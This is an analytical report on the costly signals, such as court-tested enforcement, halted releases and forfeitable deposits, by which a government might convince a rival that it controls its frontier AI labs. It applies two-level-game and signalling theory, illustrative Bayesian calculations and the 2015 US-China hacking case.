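# Costly signals that could show a rival that a government controls its AI firms

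## Why does it matter whether a rival thinks a government controls its AI firms?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind governments, but private companies build most of the systems it would cover. Suppose that the United States and China agree to halt one dangerous kind of training, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human supervision. Both governments order their companies to stop, but one company continues in secret, and six months later the other country's intelligence services find out. Officials there must decide whether the company's government broke its word or failed to make the company obey. Before signing, they would have faced a similar question about whether that government could control its companies, since they would have little reason to rely on a promise it could not enforce at home. A government can try to answer this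 question in advance with costly signals, which are actions that a government without control over its companies would find too expensive or too risky to copy.

The companies that matter most here are the frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. All of them depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run their models. The US government limits the AI chips that Chinese firms can buy through export controls, which are legal restrictions on giving foreigners goods, software or technology. For the purposes of an agreement, a government controls a lab if it can make the lab do something, or stop doing it, against the lab's own wishes. A lab's decision to stop is therefore not evidence of control if the lab would have stopped anyway.

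Governments were more involved in earlier strategic technologies than they are in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, public money and public research drove American work in nuclear physics and space exploration, whereas private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. Controlling most of the companies is also not enough. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, discussed a slowdown that several American labs had proposed, and warned that almost as much risk would remain if a single major developer defected.

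### Two-level games

*Diplomacy and domestic politics*, by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), gives the standard account of how domestic politics affects international bargains. In Putnam's metaphor, a national leader plays at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other. Putnam calls the bargaining between governments Level I and the decision at home on whether to accept the result Level II.

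Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic process that an agreement needs in order to take effect, including a formal vote such as one in the US Senate. If a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed, even though nobody held a vote. An AI lab that ignored a halt on training would be in the same position as those unions. Authoritarian systems also have ratification in this sense. One of Putnam's examples is the Japanese military, which had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

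A government can therefore break an agreement in two ways. In voluntary defection, it reneges because it expects to gain. In involuntary defection, it cannot deliver what it promised because ratification failed. Putnam gives two examples of involuntary defection from trade diplomacy. The US Congress refused to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise he had made to President Nixon in a dispute over textiles. Fear of such a failure can be enough to block a deal. Putnam writes that in 1985–87 German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could carry out any commitment to cut the budget deficit, however sincere the president was, and that their doubt was a key obstacle to economic coordination.

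Deliberate and involuntary defection call for different responses. A government that cheats by choice may stop if its partners threaten to retaliate, or if it expects to need their trust again. Threats are much less effective against a government that wanted to comply but could not. They might push it to acquire stronger powers over its companies, but that takes time, and the forbidden training would continue in the meantime. Inspectors or technical help might do more good in that case, though they would be wasted on a government that chose to cheat.

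The injured side often cannot tell whether a defection was voluntary or involuntary. In the case of the secret training run, its intelligence services see the same data centre drawing the same power whether or not the other government approved. A government that defected deliberately also has a motive to plead weakness, and Putnam notes that a shrewd negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. Pleading weakness can also help a government before an agreement is signed. Putnam calls the set of agreements that the domestic side would accept the "win-set", and a negotiator with a small win-set can extract better terms by saying that nothing more generous would be accepted at home. A foreign government therefore has good reason to discount such pleas, even when they are honest.

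A negotiator wants to look both constrained and reliable. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices from federal control. His team tried to persuade the other delegations that domestic opposition limited what he could promise, but that he could deliver whatever he did promise. Carter acted in April 1979, by administrative decision, after Congress had blocked the change for years. Germany and Japan had carried out their own parts of the bargain more than six months earlier. Putnam argues more generally that negotiators gain credibility abroad by having shown that they can deliver at home.

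### Legal power, practical capacity and willingness

A government needs three things to control a lab, and an observer who sees one of them may wrongly infer the others. The first is legal power, the authority to give the lab a binding order. The second is practical capacity, which consists of the staff, information and technical skill that officials need to know what to order and whether the lab has obeyed. The third is political leaders' willingness to accept the economic and political consequences of using that power.

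The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most model-testing expertise in the US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but as of June 2026 they did so voluntarily, and CAISI could neither license a model nor block its release. The security agencies have much stronger authority but were not designed to judge how a general-purpose model behaves. Asia Society calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in China, where the internet regulator, several ministries and the security services each have a claim to oversee AI. China still had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

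Even the extent of American legal power is uncertain. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as proof that nobody had settled who may decide whether a lab can release a frontier model. An agreement on training would also require more than restricting foreign access, because the government would need the power to stop work inside a lab's own data centres.

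A government's willingness to act varies separately from both. The companies offered little resistance in September 2026, when the heads of several American labs called for slower development. Leicht and Singer wrote that the government would have to turn the industry's consensus into rules that bound everyone, but that President Trump had shown no interest in doing so and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Two weeks later six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but it set out no consequences for a signatory that ignored it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported. An official in Beijing could read the missing penalties as a sign that Washington lacked the power to impose them or preferred not to.

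A government that is willing to control its AI firms can also run into legal limits. After a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a US judge ruled against the department. The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2026) reported the ruling, including the judge's view that the Pentagon's actions appeared designed to punish Anthropic, and concluded that government control of AI is the real danger in America. A reader interested in enforcement might have concluded nearly the opposite, that a court can stop the American government from coercing a lab.

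According to The Cairo Review, China risks weakening its AI labs when it uses its powers over them. Beijing can act on a lab through cybersecurity reviews, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of compute, among other channels. But the labs need elite engineers, open research networks and room to experiment. A heavy-handed takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work, leaving China with a lab that obeys the government but has fallen behind. This matters for an agreement to halt training, because a government that can stop its best lab may still hesitate if it suspects that the rival's labs are carrying on.

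### What each side believes at the start

Chinese writers disagree about whether private capital or the government is in charge in America. Caixin Global's *The US-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) described American AI as the work of private investors seeking revenue and higher valuations, and contrasted it with China's AI industry, which the state builds into its economic plans. The editorial board of the Beijing Cultural Review, in an essay translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, argued that right-wing investors in Silicon Valley had played up the rivalry with China and pushed for export controls and deregulation, which would mean that the companies steer the government. ChinAI's editor, Jeffrey Ding, thinks some of the essay's comparisons are too crude. Other writers treat the labs as arms of the state. *Demonstrating Restraint*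 (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthened this view. Many of the commentators surveyed in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* concluded that a company's safeguards give way once the state wants its technology for war. The business outlet TMTPost, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, saw an open power struggle between Washington and Silicon Valley that idealistic companies were certain to lose. Published commentary may not reflect what Chinese officials think in private, and the Atlantic Council adds that it suits Beijing to make American AI governance look chaotic.

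American opinion about Chinese labs divides along a similar line. US policymakers often warn that the National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law oblige Chinese companies to assist the state, including its military and intelligence services. According to The Cairo Review, American analysts often regard the labs as "nationalized in all but name". The Review instead uses the term "state steering" for a system in which private firms keep their formal independence while Beijing shapes their choices through infrastructure, purchasing and standards. An article in the security publication War on the Rocks describes how DeepSeek grew up in market competition but has since turned to state-backed investors, mainly because it was short of compute and they could provide it. The article predicts that government direction will eventually reach every Chinese AI founder who builds for foreign markets.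 For now, the steering can be loose. Leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Their testimony is useful, although executives in their position have reasons not to complain about the government to foreign visitors.

### What a mistaken estimate costs

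Whether a country signs an agreement can depend on whether it believes the other government controls its companies. Let *G* be what the country gains if the other side complies, *L* what it loses if the other side does not, and *p* the probability of compliance. Signing is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, *p* has to exceed 75 per cent. The probability *p* is the chance that the other government intends to comply multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it can make its companies comply. Suppose Washington puts the first at 90 per cent and the second at 80 per cent. Then *p* is 72 per cent, and Washington does not sign. If it put the second at 90 per cent, *p* would be 81 per cent and it would sign, with no change in its opinion of Beijing's intentions.

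The number of labs also matters. If each of five labs had a 95 per cent chance of obeying the government, and each decided independently, all five would obey only about 77 per cent of the time. Real labs watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

If a rival underestimates a government's control over its AI firms, both countries miss out on agreements that would have worked. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, suggest in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that greater confidence in the other side's compliance could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. The loss is easy to overlook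 because agreements that nobody proposes leave no record.

A country that overestimates a rival government's control over its AI firms may sign an agreement and be left exposed if those firms break it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that an agreement whose violations are hard to detect holds back the side that honours it and gives an edge to the side that defects. R Street advises talking to China but signing nothing. Its argument is about governments that cheat, but the honest side loses just as much when a company breaks the agreement against its own government's wishes.

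Overestimating a government's control does further damage after an agreement is breached. A country that believes its rival's labs do nothing without permission will mistake one lab's disobedience for a state decision, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply. The same belief can raise tension where no agreement exists. Patell and Guest worry that a country might attack to stop the United States from gaining overwhelming power through AI, and they note that an adversary may see close links between the labs and the government where few exist. Evidence of control is therefore not always reassuring. Each government might tighten its grip on its labs partly to make them governable, but the other would see this as preparation for military use, which The Cairo Review considers the biggest danger.

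## What makes an action convincing evidence of control?

A foreign government can only infer whether a rival controls its AI firms from visible evidence such as laws, fines, speeches and cancelled product launches. It has to judge whether a government without that control would have produced the same record. Economists and political scientists have studied such inferences since the 1970s under the name of costly signalling. Their work on international relations mostly concerns what governments want, but control depends mainly on what a government can do.

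### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence published the best-known model of costly signaling in 1973. In the model, employers cannot tell how productive a job applicant is, and they learn nothing from applicants' claims because every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. A degree can be convincing evidence of productivity, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to earn. Suppose that a degree raises a graduate's pay by 30 units, and that earning it takes 20 units of effort from a productive person and 40 from an unproductive one. Only productive people will earn one, so employers can rely on it. If it took 20 units from everybody, everybody would earn one and employers would learn nothing from it.

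In 1976 Spence described another method, the contingent contract, which relies on the buyer eventually finding out how good the product is. A warranty, for example, costs the maker of a reliable car very little and the maker of an unreliable one a lot, although neither pays anything on the day of the sale.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, adapted these ideas to relations between states. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. A leader can also tie hands by making a threat or promise in public, so that audiences at home will punish any retreat. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo explains that the signal must be costly because a government with bad intentions could take a costless action as easily as one with good intentions. Many real actions both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilised troops cost money whether or not they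 fight, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that they also make victory more likely and so change the leader's incentives if war comes. In a model that includes both effects, leaders can still bluff.

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the government bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does next. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these two distinctions allow four combinations, and named the two that earlier writers had not, installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted AI policies into the same four groups.

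| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does payment depend on what it does next? | Example from foreign policy | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Licensing and registration rules for AI algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining that base | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
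| Reducible | Now, with some of the cost recoverable later | Yes, it recovers the cost only by following through | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret more easily |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it backs down | Threatening war in public | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |

A single action can involve several kinds of cost. The money spent on building a nuclear base is gone, but its upkeep is a future expense, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. Observers may discount that expense because the government could close the base. Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. The government pays for them now, but they would reduce its losses in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were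 the only kind that persuaded participants when the sums were small.

CSET compiled its examples as signals of intentions, and most of them are weak evidence of control until somebody enforces them. Any legislature can pass a licensing law, but stopping an unlicensed lab from operating is much harder. Announcing a scheme to account for AI chips is also easy, but publishing complete figures every year is difficult if the chips' owners want to hide them. Labs largely develop interpretable models themselves, so these models are almost no evidence of government control. CSET also warns that companies' interests may conflict with those of the country where they are based. A rule that took the government great effort to create may therefore fail because the companies refuse to do their part.

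### What a government wants and what it can do

In Fearon's and Quek's examples, the hidden quality is resolve, meaning how much a government is prepared to suffer to get its way. Resolve and good intentions are both matters of what a government wants. A government can reveal what it wants by spending money, because a government that cared less would have kept the money.

Control is harder to reveal in this way. A government that badly wants an agreement on AI training but cannot make its labs obey would gladly spend $1 billion on a testing centre if that persuaded its rival to sign. It might even gain more from the agreement than a government with control would, since the rival's labs would stop while its own carried on.

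Control is an ability, so it is more like productivity in Spence's model than like resolve. People who cannot do algebra will fail an algebra exam, however much they want the certificate. The most useful evidence of control therefore comes from actions that a government without it would probably fail to carry out, such as making a lab abandon a product it is determined to sell. Success against a resisting lab is evidence of willingness as well as ability, because the government must have the means to compel the lab and choose to use them.

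The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to a profile, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he contrasted signals, which a government can send easily, with indices, which are hard to fake because they are too costly or too closely tied to what the government is. A minister's statement that the labs will obey is a signal. A lab's failure to launch a product after the government forbade it is closer to an index, provided that the government could not have produced that result without real authority. Later writers' "costly signals" overlap with Jervis's indices, but a signal is usually meant for someone else to see, while an index needs no intended audience.

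Evidence of control can come from actions that a government took for purely domestic reasons. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observes that outsiders can judge an AI company by anything it visibly does, whether or not it meant to communicate. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* likewise notes that some signals are unintentional. Such actions can be better evidence than a deliberate display, because the government wasn't trying to impress a foreign audience. Rosenstock also suggests considering a signal's "fakeability", or how easily someone could send it without doing what it stands for. For instance, a government and a friendly lab could stage a quarrel in which the lab loudly protests an order it has privately accepted.

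### Unwilling or unable

Peace negotiators face a similar problem when the other side's leaders have violent extremists in their own camp. After an attack, the injured party cannot be sure whether those leaders were unable to prevent it or chose not to. Kydd and Walter (2002) modeled this situation using game theory in *Sabotaging the Peace*. They found that extremists are most likely to wreck a peace process when the injured party believes the moderate leaders are strong, because it then concludes that they could have stopped the attack. When the leaders seem weak, an attack is weaker evidence of their intentions.

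Kydd and Walter argue in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that outsiders often cannot observe how hard a leader is trying to prevent attacks, and so judge mainly by whether attacks occur. Even a sincere crackdown may therefore fail to reassure them. Hamas attacked Israel in 1993 and 1994 without halting the Oslo peace process, at a time when many Israelis doubted that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat could prevent such attacks. Kydd and Walter argue that Arafat's victory in the 1996 Palestinian election made later attacks more damaging to the peace process, because Israelis now saw a popular and powerful leader who could crack down on Hamas and apparently would not.

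Applied to AI, their argument means that the same violation can damage trust far more when a government is thought to control its AI firms. Suppose Washington thinks it 70 per cent likely that Beijing sincerely intends to honour a halt on training. A secret training run has a 10 per cent chance of happening if Beijing is sincere and has control, and an 80 per cent chance if it is insincere or lacks control. Washington then discovers one. Its belief in Beijing's sincerity should fall from 70 to 33 per cent if it had been 90 per cent sure of Beijing's control, but only to 66 per cent if it had been 20 per cent sure. These figures are invented, but the direction of the result does not depend on them.

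A government that demonstrates control over its AI firms therefore gives up the excuse that it could not stop them. In Fearon's terms, it ties its hands, because its rival will treat any later violation as deliberate. A government loses little by this if it can make its firms comply and intends to. It loses more if it plans to cheat and then claim it could not control them, or if it is honest but unsure whether they would obey. In either of those cases, it may prefer to leave its rival unsure how much control it has.

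### How far one action should move an estimate

Observers can compare pieces of evidence by their likelihood ratios. An action's likelihood ratio is its probability if the government has control, divided by its probability if the government lacks control. An action with a ratio near one provides almost no evidence of control, however expensive or dramatic it was.

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a government controls its labs. Of 1,000 governments that look the same from outside, 400 would then have control and 600 would not. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

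The government announces a new rule allowing it to halt AI projects. Because announcing a rule is easy, a government with control would do this with a probability of 0.9, and one without control with a probability of 0.8. The rule would therefore be announced by 360 of the 400 governments with control and 480 of the 600 without it. Of these 840 governments, 43 per cent have control, so the announcement raises the estimate by only three points, from 40 per cent.

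Suppose instead that the government makes a resisting lab halt a profitable release. The probability of seeing this is 0.3 with control and 0.03 without, which gives 120 governments that have control and 18 that lack it. The estimated probability of control rises from 40 to 87 per cent. Such a halt is unusual even among governments that have control, but it is strong evidence because it is ten times rarer among those that lack it.

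If the rival looks for a halt and sees none, 280 governments with control and 582 without it remain, so the estimate falls only to about 32 per cent. A government with control may have had no occasion to act, or its labs may have complied early because they expected to lose a fight, so a very well controlled industry could produce few visible confrontations. Repeated inaction is stronger evidence. If five occasions passed without a halt, each with the same probabilities, the estimate would fall to about 12 per cent.

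These differences could decide whether a country signs an agreement. In the earlier case, the country needs more than 75 per cent confidence in compliance and is 90 per cent sure of the other government's intentions. Its overall confidence in compliance would be 39 per cent after the announced rule and 78 per cent after the halted release.

Weaker evidence can add up to the same effect. Two unrelated actions, each three times as likely with control as without it, would raise the estimated probability of control from 40 to 86 per cent. The actions must be separate, because five news reports of one halted release still describe one event. Patell and Guest similarly argue for combining several modest measures, because a worried adversary may need only enough reassurance not to attack.

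### Five tests

The 87 per cent figure depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real case. An observer can examine them by asking whether the firm resisted, whether the government sacrificed anything, whether a rival can verify the event, whether it affected frontier development and whether the government's power will last.

A lab's resistance matters because a lab may delay a model that is unsafe, unfinished or unprofitable and then present the delay as obedience. If the chance of such a delay under a government without control is 25 per cent rather than 3 per cent, the estimated probability of control rises only to 44 per cent. CSET says that matching messages from government and industry can strengthen a commitment. But these messages are ambiguous evidence of control, because the lab's consent could explain the outcome just as well as the government's authority. A lawsuit, a loss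 of major customers or an attempt to move work abroad is better evidence of resistance, because a lab would be unlikely to go that far for show.

The losses a government accepts are mainly evidence of its willingness to act. A halt on training could reduce a country's economic growth and perhaps its military advantage, and a government that has only punished firms it disliked has not shown that it would accept such losses. Losses cannot be the only test of control, because a government without control can also spend money or endure criticism. They are most informative when they result from making a lab obey.

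A rival also has to know the event took place. Often it will see only a report, which may be false or may leave out a private bargain. Suppose a convincing but misleading report appears in one out of every ten cases where no real halt occurred. The estimate after such a report is then 66 per cent instead of 87. For peace agreements, Kydd and Walter recommend monitoring by third parties to reduce this kind of uncertainty. But an AI lab's records are sensitive, and CSET acknowledges that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. Foreigners can check a court judgment or the public withdrawal of a product more easily than a confidential order from officials.

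The event should also concern frontier development, if that is what the agreement would restrict. Fining a company or removing a product from sale does not show that a government could stop a training run. The halted release in the example is also weak evidence of that. If a government that could not stop training still had a 15 per cent chance of blocking a release, the rival's estimate of the probability that the government could stop training would rise only from 40 to 57 per cent.

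### Whether control will last

An enforcement action shows what a government could do on one occasion, but an agreement may run for years. Patell and Guest examine the same difficulty when they ask how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. They call this policy "restraint" and identify type shift and power shift as two obstacles to demonstrating it.

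Type shift is a change in a government's hidden quality, or "type". Signalling models normally assume that this stays fixed, but leaders leave office and change their minds. In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary that has received a reassuring signal still prefers to attack if the probability of a turn towards aggression is greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the adversary's loss from a preventive war and *V* is its loss if the United States later exploited its power. If *V* is ten times *c*, a probability above 10 per cent is enough.

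This part of the argument applies to control almost unchanged. An election, a court ruling or the departure of a few skilled officials could remove a power that the government really had when it used it. In the example above, the halted release raised confidence in compliance to 78 per cent, and the country needed 75 per cent to sign. A 5 per cent chance that the government would lose control during the agreement would lower that confidence to 74 per cent, and the country would not sign. Powers that rest on legislation and permanent institutions should therefore count for more than those that depend on one leader's interest in the subject.

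A power shift changes what is at stake. Patell and Guest warn that a penalty which looks severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. For judging whether a government controls its own labs, the balance of power between them matters more than the balance between countries. A fine that would hurt a lab now may be negligible after its revenue has grown tenfold, and a government that has come to rely on the lab for defence may hesitate to shut it down. Breaking an agreement could also become more valuable as AI improves, which would make the government less willing to enforce it. Evidence from 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how a government would handle a dispute with a much more powerful lab some years later.

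Patell and Guest's argument against sunk costs applies only partly to evidence of control. They argue that a restrained government and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive attack, and that the aggressive one would pay at least as much because it expects to dominate its rivals later. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive government from sending the signal would therefore deter the restrained one too. The same is true of installment costs. This reasoning applies to building an expensive testing centre to prove control, but not to making a resisting lab stop, because a government without control may be unable to do that at any price it could afford.

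One of their more speculative proposals may work better as a signal of control than of restraint. They suggest that the United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, for example by housing AI chips abroad while using them remotely. They doubt that any politically acceptable deposit would restrain a country on the verge of dominance, which might also take the assets back by force. But suppose a government deposited $10 billion against violations by its labs. If the chance of a violation were 5 per cent with control and 60 per cent without, the expected loss would be $0.5 billion with control and $6 billion without. If the agreement were worth $3 billion to the government, it would make the deposit only if it had control, so the deposit would work like Spence's warranty. This depends on the government judging its own control correctly and on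 both sides having a reliable way to establish that a violation had occurred.

Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make a forbidden action difficult or impossible instead of costly. One version would build limits into the chips that AI systems run on, although the technology could take several more years to develop. If the chips blocked forbidden training, a rival would have less need to estimate whether the labs would obey an order to stop. The government would still have to make the labs install those chips and give up any others.

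## Have governments convinced rivals this way before?

Experiments have tested whether costly signals change what observers believe, but they concern threats of war and offers of reconciliation, so they test the general theory of signalling rather than whether a government can show that it controls its firms. Four historical cases are closer, because in them governments tried to convince rivals that they could restrain people and companies at home. These cases involve hackers, drug makers, arms dealers and chemical companies, none of them as powerful as a frontier AI lab.

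### How observers read signals in experiments

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test his four kinds of cost separately. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant then read about one kind of cost attached to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat on a scale from 0 to 6. The average ratings were as follows.

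| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs did not make the threat more credible. Ratings fell slightly, but by amounts that could be chance. High sunk costs raised ratings by 0.85 points and high tied-hands costs by 0.46. High installment costs raised them by 0.35, which could also be chance. Quek's results fit Fearon's earlier conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Reducible costs, which X got back by carrying out its threat, raised ratings at both levels, by 0.93 points when low and 1.84 when high.

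The advantage of reducible costs may be smaller than it looks. When the cost is zero, all four descriptions amount to the same threat, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone changed the ratings by more than a high sunk cost did. The reducible-cost threat started from the lowest of these zero-cost ratings, and at its highest it was about as credible as the tied-hands threat.

An earlier study suggests that senders overrate their own signals. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play signalling games for real stakes, some online and some in a laboratory. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but their opponents gave way about as often when the player had paid nothing. About half of the opponents gave way to a costless threat. The cost was low, so the result agrees with the later experiment.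 A government that fined a lab a token sum might likewise believe it had sent a message, while its rival saw no reason to revise its estimate.

Professional politicians may read signals differently from online volunteers. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how the legislators judged a country's resolve, as they did for the Israeli public. But the legislators varied considerably in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience, which did not account for them. Whether a signal convinces a foreign government may therefore depend on which officials are in office when it arrives.

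People believe threats more readily than reassurances. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The participants most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed the least reassurance to begin with. Suspicious participants tended to dismiss the same evidence, so the signal drove opinions further apart. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, participants took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as proof of hostility, but did not regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

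Evidence of control is a kind of reassurance, so the same bias probably affects it. Suppose two officials in Washington both put the chance that Beijing controls its labs at 40 per cent, then learn that a Chinese lab has abandoned a release under orders. One thinks this is ten times as likely if Beijing has control as if it doesn't, and raises the estimate to 87 per cent. The other suspects that Beijing staged the quarrel, thinks the event is only one and a half times as likely with control, and raises the estimate to 50 per cent. Both updates are correct given each official's assumptions. Beijing could do more to persuade the second official by making the event harder to stage than by making it more expensive.

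### China's arrest of hackers in 2015

By 2015 the United States had spent two years accusing China of stealing trade secrets from American companies and passing them to Chinese competitors. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a large campaign of thefts to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by Mandiant's parent company, FireEye. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against hackers, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that he might soon use them against Chinese companies.

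American officials then gave Beijing a list of suspects. "We need to know that you're serious," they told the Chinese, according to a source in Reuters' *China arrested hackers at US request*. Early in September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China arrested a handful of hackers. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage.

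Beijing gave up little by making the arrests. The Register's *China cuffs hackers at US request to stave off sanctions* (2015) described them as a show of good faith meant to prevent American sanctions, which would have hurt China much more than losing a few hackers. Even a government with little control over its hackers could probably have found several people whom American intelligence had already identified. Krebs on Security (2015) pointed out that Beijing had arrested hackers under American pressure before, so the step was less new than some reports suggested.

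Outsiders could check almost nothing about the arrests. The Washington Post broke the story a month later, citing anonymous sources, according to BBC News' *Chinese hackers arrested after US request*. Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* called the arrests a welcome concrete step beyond the presidents' words, but left open whether the suspects belonged to the PLA unit that Mandiant had exposed. The arrests showed some power over private actors if the suspects were freelance thieves, but if they were soldiers, Beijing had only disciplined its own staff. The White House was still considering sanctions and waiting to see what would follow, according to The Washington Times (2015).

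FireEye's records of break-ins gave Washington more evidence. The company tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 onwards, with more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Nearly half of the fall from 70 to five therefore came at least a month before the arrests. FireEye concluded that the causes were at work more than a year before the presidents' agreement. It also told reporters that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the agreement approached, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Beijing may have ordered restraint ahead of the summit, but the arrests can't have caused a decline that began in the middle of 2014.

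Several explanations fit these figures, and they say different things about Beijing's power over the hackers:

- **Central command.** Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye expected these reforms to leave fewer separate units hacking and to curb unauthorised operations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* also reported the firm's view that the PLA might now have central control. This would be real evidence that Beijing had gained power over people who had been acting on their own account.
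- **American pressure.** Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and by then ran FireEye, credited the embarrassment of the 2013 report, the indictments and the threat of sanctions. On this account Beijing had been able to stop the thefts all along and now had a reason to.
- **Better concealment.** FireEye described the remaining attacks as fewer but "more focused, calculated". Its figures could include only the break-ins it discovered, and what it could see depended partly on who its customers were. Hackers who had learned to hide would produce the same falling line on a chart.
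- **New targets.** Security companies saw Chinese groups turn to Russia, Japan, South Korea and other countries. One group, known as Mirage or APT 15, appeared to have given up attacking American energy companies in favour of Russian government targets.

FireEye found no coordinated change of behaviour among the groups still active, which counts against the idea that they had all received one order from the top. Thirteen groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that the victims included semiconductor makers and an American healthcare company. The agreement may have permitted some of these attacks, because it did not forbid spying on governments and two of the American firms that hackers entered in 2016 held government contracts.

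The other explanations weaken the evidence but do not make it worthless. Suppose such a steep fall had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if Beijing could restrain the hackers, and a 20 per cent chance if it could not, because they might have hidden their activity or switched targets anyway. An observer who first thought it 40 per cent likely that Beijing could restrain them would raise that estimate to 67 per cent after seeing the fall. If the chance of a fall without Beijing's restraint were 40 per cent instead of 20, the estimate would rise only to 50 per cent.

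Some in the Obama administration saw the decline in attacks as proof that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, and intelligence officials quietly confirmed the decline. But a senior official told Reuters in June 2016 that the administration was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying. FireEye analyst Will Glass thought the Chinese were "recalculating" how to use espionage, not necessarily giving it up, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

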